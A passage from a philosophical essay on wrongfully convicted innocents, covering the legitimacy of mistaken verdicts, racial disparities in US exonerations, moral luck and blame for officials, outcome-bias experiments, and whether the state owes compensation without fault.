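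Theories of agreement differ in how much they support easterners. Harsanyi's chooser would be indifferent, because average welfare is the same wherever the 20 prisoners come from. On the ex ante view, easterners have a stronger complaint than they would if everyone faced a risk of 0.02 per cent. On the ex post view, each innocent prisoner loses the same number of years wherever she lives, so an easterner would have to object to how the rules determine who is wrongly imprisoned.

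The comparison with a coin toss also fails. If a doctor knows that her coin usually favours patients from one side of town, the family of a patient who loses the toss for a ventilator can complain, even though the doctor could not have saved both patients.

### Estlund's honest mistakes

Estlund's comparison with juries was meant to show that a mistaken decision can still bind people. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2008) applies it to laws as well as verdicts. Estlund thinks an honest mistake made under a good enough procedure can be both legitimate and authoritative, meaning that people have a duty to obey it. There are limits, however, and no vote could make it permissible to boil criminals in oil.

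Estlund supports the comparison with a story about Prejuria, a community with rules against theft and assault but no courts. A dozen people say they saw a shopkeeper, Prudence Powers, sneaking out of a rival's store just before it burned down. Nobody will trade with her or protect her, and she is afraid to leave her house. Some citizens then start holding trials before panels of six people chosen at random. Estlund thinks the residents must respect the panels' decisions even if they never agreed to do so. He argues that having no courts is a humanitarian problem, like poverty, and that everyone has a duty to contribute a fair share to solving it. Refusing consent would therefore be wrong, and he also holds that a wrongful refusal does not release anyone from authority.

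Unlike ordinary fair-play arguments, this one does not require each person to benefit. But it does not fully support the jury comparison. Estlund argues that nobody may privately punish a person the panel has acquitted. He leaves open whether a jailer must keep holding someone the panel has wrongly convicted, which is Joan's case.

Uneven errors also cause trouble for Estlund's claim about consent. He thinks a justification must be acceptable from every point of view except disqualified ones, such as those of Nazis. Prejuria's church fathers might be better judges than the panels, but they are all men of one religion, and other residents may reasonably doubt their judgement. Estlund thinks nobody could reasonably doubt that the panels do better than no courts at all, but this is less clear for someone from a group whose members the panels nearly always convict. She might be no safer with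 them than with a mob, and it would then be hard to say she was wrong to refuse consent.

Estlund explains "better than random" with the example of a leak detector in a basement. The detector is no better than random if its alarm is as likely to sound when the floor is dry as when it is wet. By this standard, trials are better than random if juries are more likely to convict a guilty defendant than an innocent one. Juries that convicted 51 per cent of guilty defendants and 50 per cent of innocent ones would meet it.

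### Monaghan's three conditions

Monaghan thinks a mistaken verdict is legitimate only if the procedure is highly reliable, the mistake does not come from a predictable failure, and the procedure's errors fall fairly evenly across the population.

Monaghan also challenges Estlund's weaker requirement by imagining a court that decides guilt with a coin like his barista's, which is right 50.01 per cent of the time. Nobody would accept its verdicts, and people were outraged in 2018 when footage showed police in Georgia using a coin-toss app before deciding whether to arrest a speeding driver.

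The coin is not quite a fair example, though, because a coin flip would convict guilty and innocent defendants at the same rate. By Estlund's definition, that makes it no better than random, however often it happens to be right. The percentage of correct verdicts can also be misleading. If 900 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, a court that convicted everyone without a hearing would be right 90 per cent of the time.

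Monaghan could replace the coin with the jury that convicts 51 per cent of the guilty and 50 per cent of the innocent. Estlund might answer that a procedure must also be nearly as good as any alternative, so this jury would have authority only where people had nothing better. But Monaghan thinks that obeying a poor procedure because it is the best available is a consequentialist policy, and that such a policy does not make the procedure's mistakes legitimate.

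He uses a map to explain predictable failure. A wall map correctly shows that Germany is larger than Belgium, but it also makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, because it stretches land far from the equator. Someone who relies on it to judge Greenland's size has little or no justification for her belief, even if she has never heard of the distortion. A generally reliable court can fail similarly when the defence lawyer is much less able than the prosecutor.

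Finally, Monaghan imagines a court that is right 90 per cent of the time but makes most of its mistakes in cases against one group. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 trials, all in cases against members of a minority. If 100 of the defendants belong to the minority, the court gets all of their cases wrong and everyone else's right. If 200 do, it gets half of their cases wrong. Even if every juror is sincere, members of the minority can ask why they should obey a court that does not work for them.

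One could object that this is two procedures, a good one for the majority and a bad one for the minority. Monaghan replies that if every difference in reliability created a new procedure, each trial would be its own procedure, either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. A verdict would then be legitimate only if it was correct.

This reply does not settle which groups matter. Joan, who was wrongly convicted, looked like the robber, and if any shared feature could define a group, every error would be uneven. Rawls's idea of a starting place suggests a limit, because race can shape a person's prospects from birth and looking like a particular robber usually does not. Errors against a racial group can also lead to further errors. Many American states stop people with felony convictions from voting, so a group that is convicted too often loses influence over the laws that govern the courts.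 Monaghan reports that this rule excluded 1.5 million people in Florida in 2016, when Donald Trump won the state by 112,911 votes.

Monaghan supports his third condition by citing Rawls's doubt that long-suffering minorities must obey unjust laws. Rawls was writing about burdens that even out over time. Wrongful convictions do not even out in this way, since Joan's neighbours will not later serve wrongful sentences to balance hers, so an even burden in trials can only mean that people face similar risks.

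Uneven errors do not make every conviction of a minority defendant illegitimate. If they did, the state would have to release murderers, whose next victims might well belong to the same minority. A correct conviction is also justified by the prisoner's guilt. Uneven errors undermine the excuse for mistaken convictions, but jailers cannot tell which convictions are mistaken.

### Exonerations by race

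Of the 147 people in the National Registry of Exonerations' report on 2024, 87 (59 per cent) were Black and 115 (78 per cent) were people of colour. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2022), the Registry's fullest study of race, analysed the 3,200 exonerations the Registry had recorded between 1989 and August 2022.

| Crime | Exonerations | Black | White |
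|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 1,167 | 55% | 32% |
| Drug crimes | 554 | 69% | 16% |
| Sexual assault of an adult | 350 | 59% | 33% |
| Child sex abuse | 310 | 28% | 60% |
| White-collar crime | 77 | 10% | 79% |
| All crimes | 3,200 | 53% | 33% |

Black people make up 13.6 per cent of the American population and white people 59.3 per cent, so a Black American was about seven times as likely as a white American to be in this group. But exonerations do not directly measure how often courts make mistakes. The sevenfold difference also does not show that trials are less accurate for Black defendants, because it depends on how many people of each race police arrest and prosecutors charge.

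The researchers estimate that Black people convicted of murder are about 80 per cent more likely to be innocent than others convicted of murder. Black people make up 40 per cent of prisoners serving time for murder but 55 per cent of people exonerated of it. Dividing each group's share of exonerations by its share of prisoners gives 1.38 for Black people (55/40) and 0.75 for everyone else (45/60), and the first ratio is about 80 per cent larger than the second.

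This assumes that innocent prisoners of every race are equally likely to be exonerated. The researchers think it unlikely that Black prisoners have a big advantage, and note that Black people exonerated of murder spent about 16 years in prison, compared with 13 for white people. But two of the Registry's findings suggest they could have some advantage. Official misconduct is known to have occurred in 78 per cent of murder exonerations of Black people and 64 per cent of those of white people, and misconduct gives lawyers something to find. The people who look for errors also work mostly in big cities. Innocence organisations or special units in prosecutors' offices took part in 63 per cent of the 2024 exonerations. All 15 of Pennsylvania's were in Philadelphia, and 17 of the 20 in Illinois were in the county that includes Chicago. An innocent prisoner from a rural county, who is more likely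 to be white, may have nobody looking into his case. The disparity is probably real, but the 80 per cent figure could be too high.

The Houston drug cases are better evidence, because the laboratory tested the substances whether or not anyone believed the defendant. Black people made up 62 per cent of those cleared by its results, but only 20 per cent of the county's residents. There is no obvious reason the police's field tests would be less accurate for Black suspects. Gross and colleagues attribute the disparity to racial profiling, since the police stopped and searched Black people more often and so exposed more of them to a faulty test.

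### The judge one happens to get

Outcomes can also vary with the judge. Monaghan mentions a study in which judges were more likely to rule favourably at the start of the day or after a food break, but he allows that there may be good reason to doubt it. For one thing, the cases may not have been heard in random order. Researchers can draw firmer conclusions where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, because over many cases each judge should see a similar mix.

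American immigration courts are a well-known example. The legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag examined about 140,000 asylum decisions by immigration judges for *Refugee Roulette* (2007), and compared judges in the same court who heard applicants from the same country. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent.

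Suppose each judge heard 100 of these cases, and 50 applicants in each group qualified for asylum. The strict judge must have turned away at least 45 people who qualified, and the lenient judge must have accepted at least 38 who did not. That makes at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions. If 20 or 80 applicants in each group qualified, the minimum would still be 83, but each judge's share of it would change. So we can tell from the figures that many decisions were wrong, but not which judge was more accurate or which applicants suffered.

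The true number of mistakes could be much higher, since two judges who each accept half of their applicants may both be choosing the wrong half. It could also be lower if some cases have no right answer. American judges must decide whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, and they may reasonably disagree about what that means. But it is hard to believe that more than four-fifths of the cases were borderline.

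Unlike the racial disparities, this one is compatible with equal risk, since every Colombian applicant with a similar case had roughly the same chance of refusal before the court assigned a judge. But the court still failed Monaghan's other two conditions, because it was unreliable and a lawyer could predict a refusal once it had assigned the strict judge.

### Whether uneven error is just bad design

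If officials can predict who will suffer from a court's mistakes, perhaps they can prevent those mistakes. Uneven error would then be ordinary bad design, and the philosophical problem would concern only the errors that remain in a well-designed system. Much of the evidence supports this objection. The laboratory in Houston could have tested the substances before anyone pleaded guilty, and immigration courts could have several judges hear each case. People who suffer from such failures are victims of avoidable injustice, and explaining why does not require a theory of agreement.

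Sometimes the bad design is outside the courtroom, as when the police are careful in one district and careless in another. Under the looser standard of proof in the earlier example, 0.6 per cent of convictions were false with careful police and 5.3 per cent with careless police, so a single court applying the same rules to everyone would produce both rates. The court could use the stricter standard for defendants from the careless district, but 1.4 per cent of their convictions would still be false and 100 more guilty people would go free in every 1,000 trials, so it would be better to make the police there more careful.

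However, officials can sometimes predict an error without being able to prevent it. Of the 207 Black people exonerated of sexual assault by 2022, 128 had been convicted of raping white women, and witnesses had identified the wrong man in 101 of those cases. White Americans are known to be prone to this mistake when identifying Black strangers. Routine DNA testing before trial has almost eliminated these false convictions. Before it existed, courts could have refused to convict anyone on this kind of identification alone, but they would also have freed rapists whose victims had identified them correctly. The uneven errors were a strong additional reason for caution, but they did not remove that drawback.

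Errors may also be uneven because crime is. Suppose the murders in the invented town are concentrated in the eastern district, and the police and courts are equally careful everywhere:

| | East (10,000 people) | Rest of town (90,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Murders without courts | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Murders with courts | 300 | 200 |
| Innocent people in prison | 12 | 8 |
| Fall in each person's risk of murder | 27 points | 2 points |
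| Each person's risk of false conviction | 0.12% | 0.009% |

An easterner now runs 13.5 times the risk of false conviction, but the courts also reduce her risk of being murdered by 13.5 times as much. She seems to have no more reason than anyone else to reject the courts. So perhaps fairness requires people's risk of error to be proportional to the protection they receive, not strictly equal.

This may excuse part of the American disparity in murder cases. Black Americans are more than six times as likely as white Americans to be murdered, and about seven and a half times as likely to be exonerated of murder. Gross and colleagues think the high murder rate explains most of the disparity in exonerations, with misconduct and discrimination contributing to the rest. But proportionality doesn't account for the causes of the murder rate. If a town had confined easterners' grandparents to a district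 without jobs or adequate policing, it could hardly defend the easterners' greater risk of false conviction by citing their greater need for the courts.

Even if a state removed every unfair disparity, some people would remain in Joan's position. Suppose the estimate of 80 per cent is right, and the state makes trials as accurate for Black murder defendants as for others. Of every 18 innocent Black people whom courts would have convicted of murder under the old system, 8 would be spared and 10 would still go to prison. Nobody could tell which 8 of the 18 prisoners under the old system would have been spared, just as nobody could usually tell which cases of paralysis the influenza vaccine had caused. All 18 can object that they faced a greater risk than other people, but the 10 imprisoned under the new system could not make that objection.

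## Whether officials who acted well are to blame for bad results

The judge who sentenced Joan Tully ran her trial properly, but when the other woman confesses, he learns that he sent an innocent person to prison. Joan may still feel that he did something terrible to her, and he may agree.

The case for excusing the judge rests on the control principle, which holds that nobody deserves blame for what lies outside their control. The judge controlled how he ran the trial, but not whether the pharmacist had identified the right woman. Nagel thinks the principle is more than a generalisation from easy cases, because our blame tends to weaken when we see a new way in which a person lacked control, even if we had never considered that kind of case.

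In AskPhilosophers' *I have trouble understanding the value of moral luck as a concept*, a reader imagines a conscientious juror who convicts an innocent defendant. The reader thinks the verdict was incorrect but not morally wrong, and that the idea of moral luck adds nothing. The philosopher who replies agrees about the juror, who was neither careless nor inattentive and so, like Nagel's faultless driver, is not an example of moral luck.

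That seems right about blame, but "incorrect" is a weak word for convicting an innocent person. If a permissible conviction can still infringe that person's right, as Tomlin's paper suggests, the people who convicted Joan may owe her some response other than guilt.

### What the judge should feel

The judge will probably feel the agent-regret that Williams attributed to his lorry driver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Williams as saying of the driver that there is "something special about his relation to this happening", which does not disappear when we remind him that it was not his fault. Agent-regret may also include a wish to compensate the victim.

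Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, calls agent-regret a peculiar sentiment because it resembles self-reproach even though the driver was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. Some of it may only be doubt about whether one was careful enough. Mackenzie (2017), in *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, describes Nick, a museum visitor who snags his shoelace on a staircase and smashes some Qing vases. Perhaps Nick should have tied his laces better. A judge who looks back over a long trial can nearly always find something similar, such as a warning he could have given more firmly.

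The philosopher Susan Wolf offers a way to explain the feeling without blaming anyone. She describes an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions even when one is not to blame for them. Like generosity, it involves giving more than justice requires. A judge would show this virtue by writing to Joan and supporting her claim for compensation, rather than saying only that he had followed the law. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, suggests that tort law and restorative justice may help us respond without blame to people who cause harm through no fault of their own.

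Joan might object to treating an apology to her as generosity. Unlike the driver, who never meant to hit the child, the judge meant to imprison Joan, and he told the public that she deserved it. Only the court can withdraw that condemnation, though anyone can be sorry about what happened to her. This gives officials a reason to respond that does not depend on how they feel, and it would apply even to a judge who had retired or who was untroubled by the case.

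### Ministers who take a gamble

Nagel uses political examples to argue that results can affect moral judgment of the person who acted, not only that person's feelings. He thinks that if the American Revolution had failed and led to worse repression, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for the harm to their compatriots. He does not think success excuses everything. If Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying the Sudetenland, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs at Munich, though few people would now remember it as a great moral disaster.

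Nagel argues that people can make such judgements in advance, in conditional form, so the judgements do not only express how people feel once they know the outcome. A person who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as he runs upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. President Ford could have reasoned similarly in March 1976 that his vaccination programme would save a great many lives if the influenza pandemic came, and that he would have paralysed some people for nothing if it did not.

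Ford's conditional judgements would have been true, but they describe what he would turn out to have done and do not establish that he would deserve more blame in one case than in the other. The bath case also differs from the vaccine case, because leaving a baby unattended in a bath is careless whatever happens. Nagel suggests that blame is like a fault multiplied by the seriousness of its outcome, but this does not show that Ford would be to blame either. Multiplication changes the amount of blame, but it cannot turn a praiseworthy decision into a blameworthy one. Nagel also concedes that decisions under uncertainty fit the pattern less easily.

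Unlike Ford, legislators who adopt trial rules hardly gamble. They can be almost certain that courts will convict somebody innocent, so they cannot call it bad luck when that happens. Who the victims are and which judges sentence them are matters of chance.

If legislators are unlucky, it is because every rule they could choose would harm someone. In a footnote, Nagel mentions moral dilemmas in which a person, through no fault of his own, has only wrong options. If choosing a standard of proof were such a dilemma, legislators would do wrong whatever they chose. But most of the theories that permit fallible courts imply that at least one standard is permissible, and legislators who choose such a standard after proper thought have no more reason to blame themselves than the judge does.

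### Denying that luck changes blame

People who reject moral luck need to explain why it seems so natural to blame the unlucky more. One explanation is that we seldom know how careful an official was, and a bad outcome is evidence that he was careless. Suppose one trial in ten is conducted carelessly, and careless trials are five times as likely as careful ones to end in a false conviction. Someone who learns only that a conviction was false should raise the probability of carelessness from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent. That increase justifies an inquiry, but if the inquiry finds that the judge did everything properly, we should drop the suspicion.

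Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. If two gunmen shoot at their enemies and only one hits, he is responsible for a death and the other is not, but both are equally blameworthy. In the same way, a negligent official may be responsible for more harm than an equally negligent colleague without being more blameworthy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more recent arguments. David Enoch points out that we assess a basketball coach's choice of who should take the last shot by what she knew, whether or not the ball goes in. If we can judge rationality this way, we can presumably judge morality this way too. Matt Talbert considers two cases in which a pair of assassins shoots someone. In the first, either shot would have been enough to kill the victim, and in the second, both were necessary. Theories of causation disagree about whether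 each assassin contributed more to the death in the first case or the second, but it would be strange to wait for the right theory before deciding how much to blame them.

Talbert's argument applies to juries. When all twelve jurors vote to convict, each vote is necessary for the conviction if the law requires unanimity, but no single vote is necessary if ten are enough. A juror who slept through the evidence and voted to convict would be just as blameworthy under either rule.

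### Accepting that it does

The legal philosopher Michael Moore notes that we resent people who cause harm more than those who only risk it, and that we feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also doubts that the control principle reflects what we ordinarily mean by control. In the ordinary sense, a murderer who shoots someone dead is in control of the killing, even though a freak gust of wind could have saved the victim.

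Margaret Urban Walker argues that we would not want to live among people who accepted responsibility only for what they controlled, because we could not depend on them to help clean up after misfortunes. This is a good reason to want judges who respond to their mistakes. But people who deny moral luck can want that too, as Wolf does, so her argument gives little reason to think that mistakes increase blame.

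None of this implies that Joan's judge is to blame. Moore's examples involve people who did something wrong to begin with, and most philosophers who accept moral luck excuse those who did not. The dispute matters more for officials with small faults, who must be far more common than faultless ones. The detective in Ronald Cotton's case told Jennifer Thompson that she had done well when she picked him out. Suppose a second detective says the same to a witness who has picked the right man. The first detective helped put an innocent man in prison for eleven years, while the second did no noticeable harm. It is hard to see them as equally blameworthy, but also hard to say what the second did better.

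### Hartman's challenge to the halfway position

Many philosophers would treat the two detectives alike because it seems unfair to blame someone more for bad luck. In *Moral luck and the unfairness of morality*, Hartman (2018) argues that this reason proves too much. He compares several women who are alike in character. Killer drives home drunk from a party and kills a pedestrian. Merely Reckless drives in the same way but hits only the kerb. Works Tonight would have gone to the party and driven home drunk, but her employer called her in to work.

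According to Hartman, the most popular view is that Killer and Merely Reckless are equally blameworthy, and both more so than Works Tonight, who did nothing. Yet Merely Reckless differs from Works Tonight only by luck. If it is unfair for a pedestrian's presence to affect blame, it seems just as unfair for an employer's telephone call to do so. A person's character also depends partly on her upbringing, which she did not choose. If responsibility required freedom from every such influence, nobody would be responsible for anything, because people cannot create themselves out of nothing.

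Defenders of the popular view may say that some luck is compatible with a basic kind of fairness. Hartman suggests two conditions for this fairness. An event must depend at least partly on the person's free action or omission, and she must have had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Merely Reckless's drunk driving meets both conditions. The death that Killer caused also meets them, because it depended on her decision to drive and was a foreseeable result of it. If anything, luck in results seems less unfair than luck in circumstances, because Killer could have avoided the risk by staying sober or taking a taxi, whereas people often cannot choose which temptations they face.

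One reply is that circumstances are fair because harder choices earn more praise and less blame. Philip Swenson imagines that Alice meets a drowning child and has a 90 per cent chance of attempting and completing the rescue. If she deserves 10 units of praise for saving him and 90 units of blame for not doing so, her expected score is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 90) = 0, the same as someone who meets no child. Hartman doubts that praise and blame are ever adjusted this precisely. He also points out that people do not choose whether to take part in these moral gambles.

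The detectives make the halfway position look even harder to defend. We could say the detective was unlucky in his circumstances, because Cotton was already innocent when he spoke. We could equally say he was unlucky in the result of his remark, the false conviction. The popular view allows extra blame under the first description but forbids it under the second, so how much we blame the detective would depend on how we describe the same event.

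Hartman's argument leaves open that Killer deserves more blame than Merely Reckless but does not prove it, because the two conditions she meets are necessary for blame, not sufficient. Someone can also deny that luck in results affects blame for a reason other than fairness, for instance because we learn nothing more from results about how a person chose. Enoch's comparison with the coach is an argument of this kind, and Hartman's objection does not apply to it.

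### Experiments on outcome bias

Psychologists have tested how much results affect such judgements. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions that differed in who decided and whether the treatment worked. The students rated the same decision more highly when it succeeded, a tendency Baron and Hershey called outcome bias.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the cases with 692 people online. A 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. On years of life alone, the operation looks like the better choice, since a 92 per cent chance of fifteen more years gives an expected 13.8 years, compared with 10 if he refuses. Each participant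 read that either the man or his physician had chosen the operation, and that it had either succeeded or failed. They then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

| Who decided | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gap was 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, both large effects. In the original study, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.21. The figures are not directly comparable, because each student in the original study saw both outcomes, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded replication and classes it as successful.

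People who judged the physician after a failure were harsher, but on average they still thought the decision slightly more right than wrong. Most participants said that the outcome should be taken into account. Even the 44 who said it should not rated successful decisions higher (1.71) than failed ones (0.96). People seem to answer differently when asked about luck. According to Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments*, 90 per cent of those polled say that luck should never matter morally, though it clearly affects their judgements of imagined cases.

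Calling this effect a bias assumes that outcomes are irrelevant. That assumption is reasonable when judging the quality of a decision, but philosophers dispute it for blame, so these results alone do not discredit the intuition that luck can change blame. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery's experiments address blame more directly. People who saw a harmless and a harmful version of the same conduct side by side tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one version blamed the harmful agent more, but almost entirely because they thought he had been more negligent.

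This is quite strong evidence against Moore's use of our reactions. If we resent the unlucky official because we wrongly concluded that he was careless, we can learn little about luck from our resentment. This evidence does not prove the control principle, since most people could be mistaken about that too. It also does not fully explain agent-regret. Joan's judge does not need to guess from the result how careful he was, although hindsight may make the weaknesses in the evidence in the case look more obvious to him than they were.

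The finding also suggests how to review official decisions. An inquiry into Joan's trial could compare it with a trial on similar evidence that ended in a correct conviction, to see whether Joan's judge did anything worse. Neustadt and Fineberg knew how the influenza programme had ended when they criticised it, but their main complaint was that officials had not separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. Officials could have seen the need for this in March 1976, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight.

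### Crimes that fail and a lottery in disguise

Courts are supposed to excuse people for what they could not control, yet criminal law often makes punishment depend on luck. American law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the intended victim survived only because he tripped. The Model Penal Code, an influential set of model laws for American states, prescribes the same punishment for at least some attempts as for the completed crimes.

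Some American states have a felony murder rule, under which a person who takes part in a serious crime can be guilty of murder if someone dies during it. Teehan, in *Moral Luck and the Law*, describes Ryan Holle, a 20-year-old in Florida who let his roommate borrow his car after a night of drinking and went back to sleep. The car was used in a crime that ended in a death, and Holle received a life sentence. American judges, by contrast, are generally immune from lawsuits over their verdicts, even careless ones. One reason is that judges who feared being sued might acquit too readily. But a legal system that punished Holle for a death he did not cause can hardly treat the control principle as obvious when a judge invokes it.

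David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), looks for a better defence of punishing successful attempts more severely than failed ones. Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice, and only Dee hits. They are equally wicked and dangerous, and threatening extra punishment for success deters nobody further, because people who attempt murder do not separately choose to succeed. Success is only weak evidence of a more determined attempt. Lewis says that even if older criminals turned out to be more determined, it would still be unjust to punish people in proportion to their age.

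He then imagines that courts openly punish attempted murder with a lottery. Someone who exposed his victim to an 80 per cent risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means execution. Lewis changes this system in small steps:

1. An official draws the straws before the trial, and those who draw long ones serve a short prison sentence.
2. The official replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and the criminal dies if the stand-in victim dies.
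3. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the criminal dies if his victim died.

The last system is the familiar one, in which Dee dies and Dum goes to prison for a short time. Lewis thinks none of the steps makes the system more or less just. If he is right, existing law is fair only if the open lottery would be.

Lewis gives both sides of that question in a short dialogue. The defender of the lottery argues that everyone who is equally guilty faces the same odds, and that equal punishment has never meant equal suffering, since courts do not give cheerful prisoners longer sentences than gloomy ones. The critic objects that some of the equally guilty die while others walk free, and that the state chose to expose them to that chance. Lewis thinks the defender is winning the argument but that truth and justice are "somehow" on the critic's side. A class at Pomona College mostly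 sided with the critic. One student observed that having an equal right to vote is different from having an equal chance of winning the vote in a lottery.

Lotteries are a fair way to allocate things that people cannot share, such as a single ventilator. The student's example suggests that they are unfair when everyone can have a share, as with votes. Punishment can also be divided. Suppose murder carries 20 years and attempted murder 5, and half of all attempts succeed. Everyone who attempts murder then faces an average of 12.5 years, and the court could give each of them 12.5. Basing the sentence on whether the attempt succeeds is a lottery that makes their punishments unequal for no benefit, unless it deters better.

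False convictions are different because courts cannot spread Joan's years in prison across the population, so exposing everyone to an equal risk is easier to defend than Lewis's lottery. But Lewis's gamblers are all guilty and Joan was not. Even if she faced the same risk as everyone else before the robbery, giving her the same sentence as guilty people did not treat her equally with them.

### Calling a harm a misfortune

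Even if the judge, the jurors and the legislators are all blameless, what happened to Joan may be more than a misfortune. In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), the political theorist Judith Shklar warned against calling a harm a misfortune just because no one is to blame. People usually call a disaster a misfortune if nature caused it and an injustice if somebody did, but Shklar thought this too simple. An earthquake is a natural event, but people may be trapped under the rubble because builders ignored the safety code, and they may die there because the government was slow to send help.

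Shklar used the term "passive injustice" for the failure of officials and citizens to prevent or relieve harm when they could. Where people draw the line between misfortune and injustice therefore depends partly on what they are willing to do for the victims. Those who would have to pay or change their habits have an interest in calling the harm bad luck, so Shklar wanted victims to have a proper hearing before anyone else decided whether the harm was an injustice.

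Her point does not make every harm an injustice. The state could always spend more on investigations, and it may reasonably stop when preventing another false conviction would cost too much. The experiments on outcome bias also give some reason to fear the opposite error, in which people faced with a terrible result blame someone who did nothing wrong. But an official is excused only for what he could not have known or done at the time, and new evidence can end that excuse. Joan's judge is not to blame for the verdict. If the other woman confesses on a Monday and a prosecutor leaves her statement in a drawer until Friday, the prosecutor is to blame for Joan's four extra days in her cell.

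## What is owed to the people an institution has harmed

By the time a court quashes Joan Tully's conviction, she has lost four years, her job and her reputation. If the judge, the jurors and the legislators all acted properly, she can't demand compensation for misconduct. She needs some other basis for a claim, or the state could release her without paying her anything.

### Debts without fault

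A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard survives by breaking the window of an empty cabin and sheltering inside. Nearly everyone thinks that she may break in and that she should pay for the window. The philosopher Joel Feinberg invented the case, and Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, sets out an influential explanation of it. The hiker's need outweighs the owner's right to keep people out of her cabin, but because of that right the hiker still owes her compensation. On this account, compensation requires only that somebody infringed a right, even if the act wasn't wrong. Tomlin's paper allows us to describe the permissible conviction of an innocent person as an infringement of this kind.

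Spafford himself thinks the explanation fails. In one of his cases, a woman whose car has broken down walks up to a stranger to ask for help. Her identical twin is a mass murderer on a killing spree. The stranger has seen the twin's picture on the news and knocks the woman unconscious before she can speak. Spafford thinks the stranger has wronged her, but the stranger had good evidence that she was about to kill him and was not careless in relying on it. Spafford thinks it would be unfair to make him pay for her injuries, and concludes that infringing a right does not by itself create a duty to pay.

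The pharmacist who mistook Joan for someone else is in much the same position, and it would be unfair to make her compensate Joan. Making the public do so seems much less unfair. If Joan received £400,000 and 40 million people shared the cost equally, each would pay a penny.

But if the public pays because Joan was unlucky, it is hard to see why she should come before someone with a hereditary disease, who was just as unlucky. *Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them* goes some way towards accepting this, arguing that requests for compensation make more sense as claims about fair distribution than as claims to have a wrong corrected. Joan can still reply that her neighbours were safer because of the courts that imprisoned her, whereas nobody gains from a hereditary disease. In *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, Cai (2022) argues on this basis that when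 a society's choice of institutions imposes a risk, the people who benefit from it should share the cost of compensating those whom it harms. Cai thinks this principle supports social insurance, and it gives Joan a claim even if nobody wronged her.

### The farmer and the fifty cents

Kumar, who holds the ex ante view, also thinks people should be compensated for harm even when no one has wronged them. He thinks people may fly over the farm of Jeb, who never flies, only under a principle that requires due care and entitles anyone who is hurt to compensation. Cai supports this by arguing that Jeb can reasonably reject a rule if another would provide a similar benefit at lower risk to him. Airlines can make accidents rarer by inspecting their planes. Once they have done all they can to prevent accidents, they can still improve Jeb's prospects by promising to compensate him, which would make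 an accident less bad for him.

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) accepts that the ex ante view can require compensation, but argues that it cannot require the right kind. In his version of the case, Jeb survives but loses his left arm. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten will be injured. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss. The state could pay that sum to each person the debris hits, or it could pay everyone at risk fifty cents, which is the same sum multiplied by the probability of injury.

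| | Pay the injured | Pay everyone at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jeb receives | $500,000 | $0.50 |
| An uninjured neighbour receives | $0 | $0.50 |
| Value to each person beforehand | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Expected total cost | $5 million | $5 million |

Before anything falls, the schemes are worth the same to everyone, so on the ex ante view nobody can reasonably reject either. If the state offered everyone a dollar instead of fifty cents, the second scheme would be better on this view, and Jeb would have no claim beyond his dollar after losing his arm. Endörfer plausibly calls this callous.

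Kumar could reply that everybody has a duty to help people in serious need when doing so takes little sacrifice. Endörfer asks how much help this duty requires. If it requires only stopping the bleeding and driving Jeb to hospital, he is still far worse off than he could easily have been. If it requires help worth about $500,000, defenders of the ex post view can appeal to the same duty. Jeb's loss would then no longer give them a reason to ban flying, and the ex ante view would no longer seem the more permissive theory.

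Cai suggests that guaranteed compensation would also spare people the fear of an uncompensated injury. Endörfer doubts that anyone is very afraid of a one-in-a-million risk, and argues that the state could add a little to the fifty cents to compensate anyone who is.

A better reply is that most people are averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance. They would rather have $500,000 when they need it than fifty cents now. Endörfer answers that they would still give up the insurance for a large enough payment, such as $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, and those who had to pay could surely object. But his argument doesn't need such a large figure. If someone expects to earn $1 million in her lifetime, and the benefit she gets from money rises with its logarithm, as economists often assume, then full insurance against a one in a million chance of losing half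 her earnings is worth about 69 cents to her. Paying everyone 70 cents instead would cost $7 million in total, and Jeb would lose his $500,000 because his neighbours each preferred a payment worth about a cent more to them than the insurance.

Paying everyone fifty cents and also paying the injured $500,000 doesn't help either. That package is worth a dollar to each person in advance, so the state could again offer everyone slightly more than a dollar and nothing more to Jeb.

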